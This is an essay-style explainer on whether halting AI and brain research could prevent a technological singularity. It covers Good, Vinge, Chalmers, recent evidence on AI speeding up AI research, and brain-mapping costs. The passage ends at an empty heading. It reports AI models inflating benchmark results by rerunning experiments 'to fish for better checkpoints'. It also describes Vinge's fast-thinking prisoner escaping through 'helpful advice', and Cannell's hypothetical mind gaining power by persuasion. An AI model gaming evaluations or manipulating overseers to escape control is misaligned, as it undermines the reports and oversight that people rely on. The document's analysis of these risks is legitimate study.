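# Could a Halt to Brain Research and AI Research Prevent the Singularity, and What Would It Require?

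## The Singularity and the argument that only a total halt could prevent it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which minds much more capable than human ones drive invention, and technological change moves beyond what people can predict or control. The idea is about as old as the computer. Some of those who expect a singularity look forward to an end to disease and scarcity, while others fear human extinction. Some people argue that only an immediate halt, in every country, to research on both artificial intelligence (AI) and the workings of the cerebral cortex could prevent it. They often add that such a halt cannot happen.

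### Good's ultraintelligent machine and Vinge's Singularity

The British statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine would design better machines than people do, those machines would design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

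Good's argument depends mostly on his definition. A machine that is better than people at everything is also better at designing machines, but Good still had to assume that such a machine can exist and that each improvement leaves room for another. Later writers require less of the machine, which could be very bad at poetry as long as it can do AI research. In current use, an intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which such machines build better ones, which do the research faster still.

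Whether the loop accelerates without limit depends on how long each round takes. If the first machine needs two years to design its successor, and every later machine needs half the time its predecessor took, the rounds last 2, 1, ½ and ¼ years and so on, and the endless series adds up to four years. If every round takes two years, progress continues at a constant pace. If each round takes longer than the one before, because researchers find the easy improvements first, the loop slows down.

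Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, gave the event its name. Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, presented the paper at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research center. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving an answer, as 1/x does when x reaches zero. Vinge used the word for the moment when technology creates intelligence greater than human and "our old models must be discarded". He argued by analogy that the break would be sudden. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. Machines that ran such experiments at far higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans left the animals.

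He based his timing largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and 2030 is four years away. He also wrote that he could be wrong if single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed. The computers of 1992 could then have been ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) less powerful than a brain. In that case, hardware progress would level off before anything "woke up", and people would have very powerful machines but no Singularity.

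Vinge distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is human-like but runs faster, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which is better in kind. He doubted that speed could turn the first into the second, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to a single human insight. But he thought a weakly superhuman mind could still be dangerous. He expected that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that also allowed the prisoner to escape. Today a superhuman mind is usually called a superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

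### Three senses of the word

Writers have used "singularity" to mean at least three different things. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, sorted these meanings into schools in the 2000s, and people still use his classification.

The oldest sense of "Singularity" is accelerating change. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann in the 1950s about technical progress that kept speeding up and seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge, who quotes the recollection, thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, not superhuman minds. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who puts the Singularity at 2045, is the best-known person to have since used the word in this sense. A forum post, *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers*, gives his definition as a period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms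 human life irreversibly, and calls it rather vague. The definition is vague enough to cover a great deal. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's hope that an AI will one day recover his father's DNA from the grave, add the memories of people who knew him, and produce a likeness that can hold a conversation.

In a second usage, the singularity is the point beyond which the future can't be predicted. Nobody can work out in detail what a much more intelligent mind will do, so forecasts fail once such minds take over. Vinge reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future", which had once seemed millions of years away and now seemed close.

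Another school expects an intelligence explosion, the loop Good described. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?*, a later post built on Yudkowsky's scheme, lists Good and Yudkowsky as advocates of this view. It also adds a control group of people who expect no singularity, only growth that slows to a linear rate or less while birthrates fall. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) likewise distinguished an intelligence explosion from broader claims about accelerating change or the limits of prediction.

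From here on, "Singularity" means roughly what Vinge meant by it: a point at which minds much more capable than humans drive technological change beyond human prediction or control. This is closest to the intelligence-explosion sense, with the failure of prediction as a consequence. "Intelligence explosion" still refers to the feedback loop, because a Singularity and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other. For example, a society of copied human brains running at high speed might bring on a Singularity before any machine had improved its own design.

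What a halt would have to stop depends on what "singularity" means. In *What can be done to protect us from the dangers*, dr.syntax (2009) asked a science forum how humanity could protect itself from the technological singularity. RyanJ replied that there was not much to be done "except going agrarian". Another member, bascule, pointed out that this would cause a very large number of deaths, since the present population depends on advancing technology. RyanJ defined the singularity as technological evolution at an exponential rate or faster. Under that definition, his answer is about right, because people would have to stop technology in general. If superhuman minds are what define the singularity, a halt would need to cover only the research that might produce them.

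### The routes to a superhuman mind

Vinge named four ways in which science might get there:

- Engineers may develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, may "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- Interfaces between people and computers may become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

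He thought only the biological route would not need large improvements in hardware. He called the networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought they were very likely an easier route than AI alone, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He thought the internet was moving fastest of all the projects he discussed and might lead to the Singularity before anything else.

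AI research is work on the methods, software and machines that let computers do tasks that people need intelligence to do, such as understanding language, writing programs or proving theorems. Most of it now consists of training large neural networks, which takes a lot of compute (the computing power used to train or run an AI system).

Cortical research is the study of how the cerebral cortex computes. The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain that supports perception, language and planning. The research includes mapping, simulating and copying the cortex's circuits, and ranges from tracing connections in animal tissue to building neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses. Its most ambitious goal is whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would.

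Knowledge of the cortex could serve several of Vinge's routes, although none mentions it by name. It could help engineers design thinking machines, connect people to computers, or enhance human brains directly. Online discussion around 2010 and 2011 focused on the first use. The reasoning was that if neuroscientists understood the basic cortical circuit, engineers could rebuild it in electronics, whose switches work about a million times faster than neurons. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience a year in about thirty seconds. That would be weak superhumanity in Vinge's terms, and it would owe more to neuroscience than to AI research as most people understand it.

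### The argument, premise by premise

A total halt means ending all AI research and all cortical research in every country. A partial halt means banning or limiting only some of that research, such as the largest training runs or work aimed at superintelligence.

1. Continued research will lead to superintelligence and so to a Singularity.
2. AI research and cortical research would each be enough alone, so both must stop.
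3. No partial halt would be enough.
4. Delay makes a halt harder, so it must begin at once.
5. One project anywhere would be enough, so the halt must cover the whole world.

*Conclusion:* only a total halt, immediate and worldwide, could prevent the Singularity.

*Feasibility claim:* a total, immediate, worldwide halt cannot be achieved, so the Singularity cannot realistically be prevented.

The feasibility claim is separate from the argument. The premises concern what it would take to prevent the Singularity, and they could all be true even if governments were able to agree on a halt.

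The complete argument is a reconstruction with no known single author. Its parts come from writers who mostly had other purposes. Premise 1 has the most support. Shulman and Armstrong list people who had argued that AI able to replace humans in almost every field, including AI research, would arrive this century and greatly speed up technology. The list includes Good, Vinge, Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers, the roboticist Hans Moravec, and Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning.

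Few people state premise 2, though the 2009 forum thread comes close. A member called Mr Skeptic argued there that AI is just one path to a singularity, because anything that improves itself, and gets faster at doing so, would have the same effect. Humans could do it too, he wrote, "once we understand the biological basis of intelligence". He recognized both routes and thought the outcome inevitable, but nobody in the thread proposed closing both fields. The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?* also compares biology with engineering. It argues that plenty of rules cover experiments that might accidentally produce a "smart" laboratory animal, for instance by putting human-sourced neurons into a primate embryo, but none cover engineering that could lead to the singularity. Pointing out this gap in regulation is not the same as asking either field to shut down, and laws such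 as the European Union's AI Act have since narrowed it.

*Why a research ban?* is a clear recent statement of premises 3 and 4, though only for AI. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The page argues that a ban must also cover research on algorithms, because controls on specialized chips could stop working if researchers found algorithms good enough to train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware. Further breakthroughs might also make it effectively impossible to stop people from building such AI, which is a reason to begin early. Premise 5 and the feasibility claim both draw partly on Vinge, who held that competition makes the Singularity unavoidable if it is possible.

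Someone who rejects one of these premises would demand something different. Without premise 2, halting AI research might be enough, and brain research could continue. Without premise 3, governments could settle for a cap on training runs. Without premise 5, a group of leading countries could act by themselves. Premise 4 supports its conclusion a little less firmly than the others do, because a halt that becomes harder may still be possible later. It supports starting soon, but it supports starting at once only if the difficulty rises quickly or passes some point of no return.

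### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The word "only" makes the conclusion a claim about a necessary condition, one without which the result cannot happen. A sufficient condition guarantees the result. If a bath has its plug in and both taps running, turning off the hot tap is necessary to prevent an overflow but not sufficient, because either tap alone would eventually make the bath overflow. Turning off both taps is sufficient as long as no water is getting in from anywhere else.

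Premise 2 treats AI research and cortical research as the two routes to the Singularity. Even if it is right, the premises establish only that a total halt is necessary, not that it would be enough. Vinge's list gives a reason to doubt that it would be. Geneticists might raise human intelligence without studying cortical circuits, and networks of people and computers might grow more capable through ordinary engineering that nobody calls AI. Mr Skeptic went further and counted civilization itself as a self-improving system, since new technology brings in the resources for more research. Closing that route would require going back to an agrarian society after all. These slower routes may never produce minds far above the human level, in which case a total halt would be sufficient in practice, but none of the five premises provides evidence for that.

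### Two opposite morals

Before recommending a total halt, someone who accepts all five premises still has to decide whether a Singularity would be bad enough to be worth preventing, and whether the feasibility claim is true.

People who think the singularity would be disastrous, and that a halt is at least worth attempting, conclude that research should stop now. *If Anyone Builds It* presents its research ban as very bad news and a regrettable necessity. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* calls for a milder measure, stopping AI development until people have had a "necessary safety conversation". In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, called for relinquishment, which means deliberately choosing not to develop certain technologies or pursue the knowledge behind them.

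People who share the fear but accept the feasibility claim prepare for the Singularity instead. dr.syntax and Mr Skeptic agreed that since it was coming anyway, the best hope was for the best-intentioned researchers to get there first, with enough money that they need not cut corners on safety. Vinge similarly saw room to influence the outcome. He thought physical extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening one, but wrote that people were still free to set the initial conditions, much as a small push can affect which way an avalanche starts. He recommended human-computer projects as a way to use that freedom.

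Some enthusiasts for superintelligence also claim that a halt is infeasible. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that any attempt to stop superintelligence is futile because it is now a core driver of economic and national power, and urges developing it at full speed. Its author considers creating "superintelligent mind children" a cosmic duty and would presumably oppose even a ban that worked.

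The morals diverge so easily partly because premises 2, 3 and 5 each make the necessary halt larger, and a larger halt is harder to achieve. If a single laboratory in any country could undo the whole effort, that is a reason to demand worldwide coverage and also a reason to doubt that anyone will achieve it. If a limit on the largest training runs turned out to be enough, the conclusion would be false, and the feasibility claim would matter much less, since it concerns only a total halt. Unlike the premises, the feasibility claim also depends on what people decide to do. Governments that believe a halt is hopeless will not try to negotiate one, and their failure to try will then look like evidence that a halt was hopeless.

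## Whether continued research would lead to a Singularity

Good argued in a few sentences for something like premise 1, that continued research will lead to a Singularity. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) reconstructed Good's reasoning as a numbered argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to identify the step that fails.

### Chalmers's argument and its defeaters

Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three steps, each with the proviso that no "defeater" gets in the way:

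1. Before long, people will build AI.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

*Conclusion:* unless a defeater intervenes, AI++ will exist before too long.

He was generous about time. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades.

For the first step, Chalmers pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. He also argued that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second step depends on how engineers build the first AI. Some methods of making intelligence do not improve with practice. For example, people have been having children for a long time but have not learned how to produce geniuses. But if engineers get AI by training a learning system, they can probably get AI+ by improving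 the learning algorithm or training for longer.

The third step, which is Good's, assumes what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence after 49 generations is more than 100 times its starting level.

A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers listed disasters, shortages of resources such as energy, disinclination (people or machines lose interest in going further) and active prevention, which includes a deliberate halt. Among the philosophers who replied to him, Prinz (2013) took disaster most seriously, since human life may end long before any singularity. Chalmers thought disinclination and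 prevention were the most likely defeaters, although he doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely.

Chalmers distinguished defeaters from structural obstacles, which would make his argument unsound. Intelligence might have a ceiling not far above the human level, humans might not be clever enough to start the process, or returns might diminish. Laws and treaties cannot change these obstacles. A halt is a defeater, so it could prevent a Singularity even if all of his reasoning is right. Premise 1 is about what happens if research continues, so a halt would not make it false, though a structural obstacle could.

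The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk and complained on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers did define them in the published paper, but only by comparison with human intelligence, and some psychologists doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing. Chalmers answered that the argument doesn't need the word "intelligence". It needs some ability, such as programming, that can be used to build systems with more of that ability, and a link from that ability to others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. This version is easier to test, because researchers don't have to settle how intelligent a model is before measuring how much AI research it can do.

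### How much depends on returns to research

Chalmers thought diminishing returns might be the most serious structural obstacle. In a simple model, each doubling of all the research done so far yields *r* doublings of capability, AI systems do all the research at a speed proportional to their capability, and the first doubling of capability takes one year.

With *r* = 2, total research has to grow by 41% for capability to double. The second doubling needs 41% more work than the first, but the systems doing it are twice as fast, so it takes about 8.5 months. The next three take 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and infinitely many doublings would take about 41 months in total. Physical limits would end the process before capability became infinite, but capability could be far above the human level by then.

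With *r* = ½, total research has to quadruple for capability to double. Each doubling needs four times as much work as the one before, but the systems doing it are only twice as fast, so the doublings take 1, 2, 4 and 8 years. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. At *r* = 1 that factor is 1, so capability grows exponentially.

Capability never stops growing even with *r* = ½, but it does level off in Chalmers's own illustration of diminishing returns. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain, then 2.5% and so on, capability levels off about 21% above where it began. Premise 1 would fail in that case. It could still hold with a low *r*, because a slow loop, with help from human researchers and new chip factories, might reach superintelligence after some decades. Chalmers saw little reason to think that evolution had happened to stop just short of a ceiling on intelligence.

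The model leaves people out, so for now it overestimates the speed of research. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old pace, research would go only five times as fast. Measuring *r* is also difficult because AI companies have added researchers and chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced a given improvement.

### Experiments need chips

Another objection is that AI research depends on experiments. Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes compute, and software can't manufacture chips. If a laboratory has ten times as many AI researchers but the same number of chips, each researcher has a tenth as many chips to experiment on. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges that chip production, electricity grids or the connections between chips might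 limit progress more than intelligence does.

AI systems that do research also use up compute. OpenAI, quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, reported that the share of its research compute spent running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

The usual reply is that better software gets more out of the same chips. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. A laboratory that trains its test models faster can run more tests on the chips it already has. Better researchers also waste fewer experiments, and they may learn enough from small models to avoid training some large ones.

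OpenAI's staff already treat compute and AI labor as partly interchangeable. In a survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. The argument that AI labor can make up for scarce compute is stronger over a year or two than over a decade, because small experiments may mislead and researchers eventually have to test ideas at full scale. Saving compute can postpone a chip shortage, but whether it can do so until superintelligence is reached is unknown.

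### What AI can do in AI research

By one measure, AI has improved very quickly at research tasks. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, estimates how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails half the time. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, traced this figure from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026. Many of the tests are too easy for later models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the abilities most useful for AI research and development (R&D) were getting harder to measure.

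Most of these tasks have a clear goal. Two experiments in 2026 tested whether AI could do research without one, or come up with something new.

Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether two AI models could match a recent human invention, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They chose models that had never seen the paper on this technique, gave each 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access, and asked for a new training method that would beat a strong existing one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if the testers ignored how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a method that brought no improvement.

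Both models also inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match it, so a lack of ideas can't be the whole explanation. But the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye expected that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

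In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credits for experiments. The papers' authors graded the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

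The agents did all the engineering. They debugged the computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results, although most of the researchers Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. They failed on judgment. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and when AI reviewers criticized the study's design, they added caveats instead of changing it. Both left more than half their budget unspent. A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

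Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. More importantly, Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is improving well-defined scores, which AI already does well. Anthropic argues that it is mostly the latter, since ideas like the Transformer (the design behind current language models) come years apart and most progress is incremental.

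In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, four recent improvements were made with AI help. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* credits humans with deep contributions such as Muon, a new optimization method that cut training time by 21% in October 2024. If AI can only find easy improvements, the loop of AI speeding up AI research will slow down once those run out, unless people keep opening up new areas that contain more of them.

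### How much faster the laboratories are going

AI companies already delegate a lot of their work to AI. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

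Anthropic has also had agents work on the open research problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. The agents did better than people when they had a score to improve, which Kirgis and colleagues' agents did not have.

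The best evidence on overall speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

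In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors), Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI's contribution it would be about 1.2 times what it was before.

Readers have good reason to treat these figures with caution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

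METR gave little weight to staff who said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. Speeding up one person's tasks does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a true fourfold gain would make AI help worth as much as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The author considered that very unlikely.

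The failed experiments and the doubled pace are compatible. METR's interviewees said that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, with people still in charge, whereas the experiments by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues tested it working alone. A model with poor research judgment can still save a good researcher months of coding. AI is therefore already helping people build better AI, but people are still part of this feedback loop. A single doubling of pace doesn't show whether *r* is above 1, because a very useful tool could double the pace once without raising it further. A pace that kept rising as AI took over more of the work, even without a faster supply of chips, would be evidence of a strong loop.

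METR saw no sign that a shortage of algorithms, compute or data would block further progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident about this, having changed its mind several times during the investigation.

### What Allen and Greaves got wrong and right

In a well-known 2011 article, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's claim that a singularity was near. They argued that faster computers would not be enough, because someone would also have to write the software, which would first require a detailed scientific understanding of human cognition. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress toward that understanding, because the more scientists learn about a natural system as complicated as the brain, the more specialized knowledge they need to go further. They also described existing AI programs as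 narrow and brittle. They thought people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

Their claim that software had to wait for a theory of cognition was wrong. Engineers built general-purpose systems without one, by training large networks on huge amounts of data. The description of AI as narrow was fair in 2011 but no longer is. The same kind of model now writes software, answers questions in ordinary language and does advanced mathematics. Rodriguez mentions that in 2026 AI helped settle a problem that mathematicians had been unable to solve for 87 years.

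Allen and Greaves were right that hardware alone would not produce a Singularity. Chalmers had said the same a year earlier, adding that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms and that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. The brain also remains very hard to understand. Applied to AI research itself, the complexity brake means that *r* is below 1. Progress since 2011 has not refuted this claim, because companies have enormously increased their spending on researchers and chips over the same period.

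Premise 1 is therefore much more plausible than it was in 2011, but "will lead" is still too strong. Nobody has shown that current methods can supply the judgment that agents lack, or that returns will hold up until superintelligence. But nobody has found a limit either, and Anthropic reports that its models' judgment is improving along with their other abilities.

### What the strength of the loop means for a halt

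If the loop is weak, progress continues to depend on people and chips, which governments know how to count and restrict. In the example with *r* = ½, capability is eight times its starting level after seven years and sixteen times after fifteen. A halt that began two or three years late would still come before most of the growth, and even slowing the chip supply might delay that growth for a long time.

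With a strong loop, most of the growth comes at the end. In the example with *r* = 2, capability is only four times its starting level after 20 months. After 36 months it is 64 times, and about five months remain before the model reaches its limit. Governments that waited for unmistakable evidence would have very little time to reach an agreement. Until AI takes over the whole research process, however, stopping the human researchers would stop the loop.

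A ban on releasing new models would not stop AI from speeding up AI research, because Anthropic already speeds up its research partly with models it has never released. A halt would have to cover what companies do with AI internally, including using existing models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. How much time is left is uncertain. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* includes a naive extrapolation that puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This assumes that the trend on easily checked tasks will extend to tasks that need judgment, where agents failed in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more restrained. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already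 have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

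## Whether brain research alone could produce a superhuman mind

AI companies already use AI to speed up AI research, with people still directing the work. Neuroscience has no comparable feedback loop, yet under premise 2, cortical research is enough on its own to produce a superhuman mind. That is true only if neuroscientists' work would still lead to one after every AI laboratory had closed.

### What counts as cortical research

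At least four kinds of work go by that name:

- *Mapping circuits.* Researchers slice brain tissue, photograph the slices under a microscope and trace the synapses, the connections between neurons. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
- *Emulating a whole brain.* Modelers combine a wiring diagram with recordings of brain activity and run the result on a computer.
- *Extracting the cortex's learning method.* Theorists work out how the cortex learns and write a program that learns in the same way, without copying the biology.
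- *Building neuromorphic hardware.* Engineers design brain-like chips.

Only emulation and the learning method could lead directly to a mind. Someone would still have to build a model from a wiring diagram or supply a program for a chip to run.

Many projects are hard to classify because they combine brain research with medical care. The largest piece of human cortex mapped down to its synapses came from an epilepsy operation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes it as about one cubic millimeter of tissue, in which software identified some 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Other teams record from single neurons while a patient's skull is open for surgery. One team followed 685 neurons in eight people listening to speech and found individual cells that responded to particular consonants, vowels or pitches. Both kinds of project study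 how the cortex computes. Under a total halt, surgeons could still operate, but scientists could not use the operations to study the cortex.

Brain implants are both a treatment and a source of data. Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes, and by 2025 three people with paralysis had used it for more than 4,900 hours, mostly to control a computer. It resembles the human-computer interfaces on Vinge's list of routes to superhuman intelligence, but so far it has not given anyone superhuman abilities. Its users control a cursor at up to 8 bits per second, which is slower than ordinary speech. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) puts speech at around 10 bits per second.

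Researchers can compute with living neurons by growing nerve cells on a chip whose electrodes stimulate the cells and read their signals. A ban on studying or copying cortical circuits might not cover this, because the device uses real neurons instead of imitating them, and a ban on training software might not cover it either. Living cells fire no faster in a dish than in a head, so the approach lacks the speed that makes electronic brains worrying. Its nearer-term use is to supply data. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest recording from human cells in a dish to help build brain models, since researchers can do little inside a living person.

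### Cannell's thirty-second year

In a 2011 estimate, Jacob Cannell, who writes about the brain and AI, described a mind that would live through a year in about thirty seconds. He imagined engineers with a large budget and a complete understanding of the brain's circuits. He thought such an understanding was not far off for the cortex, because the same circuit repeats throughout it. The engineers would rebuild the circuit from memristors, electronic components that can store the strength of a connection and apply it to a signal, roughly as a synapse does.

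His arithmetic had three parts:

- *Size.* The brain has about 10^14 synapses, and each would need one memristor. Cannell put the total at a couple of hundred terabytes of memory, or about two bytes per synapse.
- *Cost.* Hewlett-Packard expected to sell memristor memory in 2013. Cannell assumed it would compete with flash memory, which cost about $2 per gigabyte and would soon cost half that. At $1 per gigabyte, 200 terabytes cost $200,000.
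- *Speed.* A year lasts 31.5 million seconds, so a million-fold speedup shortens it to 31.5 seconds.

The $200,000 covered only memory. Cannell estimated that about 100 gigabits per second flow between the regions of a brain, so running one a million times faster would require 100 petabits per second. He hoped on-chip optical links would eventually carry that much data, and thought the full-speed machine might use a megawatt of power and cost millions of dollars.

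The estimate of size has held up well. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a count of 164 trillion synapses for the human neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the cortex. Olin-Ammentorp assumes 4.7 bits per synapse and calculates that the whole brain stores between 59 and 590 terabytes.

Cannell was wrong about the hardware. About twelve years later, he wrote that memristors had gone through a cycle of hype and collapse, although research on them continued. AI companies used clusters of graphics chips instead. He explained that these clusters cannot run large brain-like networks at high speed but can train smaller Transformer networks perhaps 10,000 times faster, which led to GPT-4. He had correctly expected highly parallel chips to win, but the companies used them to run networks quite unlike a cortex.

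The estimate also assumed a complete understanding of the circuit, which is the hardest part and which nobody has fifteen years later. Readers pointed out at the time that he had gone from a fast artificial neuron to a working cortex without explaining how. One added that synapses grow, and that a brain does some of its computing by determining where they end up.

Even if someone built it, the machine might not start an intelligence explosion quickly. Cannell pointed out that everything around such a fast mind, including its computers, would seem a million times slower to it. Compiling a simple program would feel like it took a year. He therefore expected the mind to write a book every thirty seconds and gain power by persuading people. It could be very dangerous, but it would still have to wait for experiments to run and for factories to make chips.

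### How far the maps have come

In September, *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the largest brain map so far, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain's team at Google and its partners had spent a decade on the map. In 2020, they had published a map of half of a female fly's brain, with 25,000 neurons.

The largest detailed map of mammal cortex covers one cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex. Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* reports that more than 150 scientists worked on it for seven years, cut the sample into 25,000 slices and produced 1.6 petabytes of data. Software did most of the tracing, and by January 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 of the long fibers that carry the neurons' signals.

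| | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,000 | 125 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, one cubic millimeter | 120,000 | 523 million |
| Human cortex, not yet mapped | 16 billion | 164 trillion |

A human cortex has as many neurons as 133,000 of those cubic millimeters and as many synapses as about 310,000. At 1.6 petabytes per cubic millimeter, the data would total 210 to 500 exabytes (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes). At the same pace, the mouse team would need more than 900,000 years to map it.

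Methods for mapping brains neuron by neuron keep getting cheaper. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the first complete map of a nervous system, a roundworm's, published in 1986. In recent work on young zebrafish, it costs about $100. At that price, reconstructing a human cortex would cost $1.6 trillion, and probably more, since mammal neurons are larger and harder to trace. If the price fell by the same factor again, which took about forty years the first time, the cortex would cost about $10 billion, which a government or a large company could afford.

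The next one could come sooner, because much of the saving came from AI. Programs that trace neurons through stacks of images have replaced much human labor, and the proofreading that people still do is the kind of well-defined task where AI is improving fastest. The two halves of premise 2 are therefore less separate than they look. If AI research stopped, brain mappers could keep their current tools but would lose the main thing that has been making their work cheaper.

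The number of microscopes needed is another limit. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that scanning a whole human brain in ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes, and they compare the necessary facilities to semiconductor factories. Current projects are much smaller. Januszewski and Jain expect the next maps to cover a complete zebrafish brain and part of a mouse brain, and they consider mapping a human brain not yet feasible.

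### From a map to a working brain

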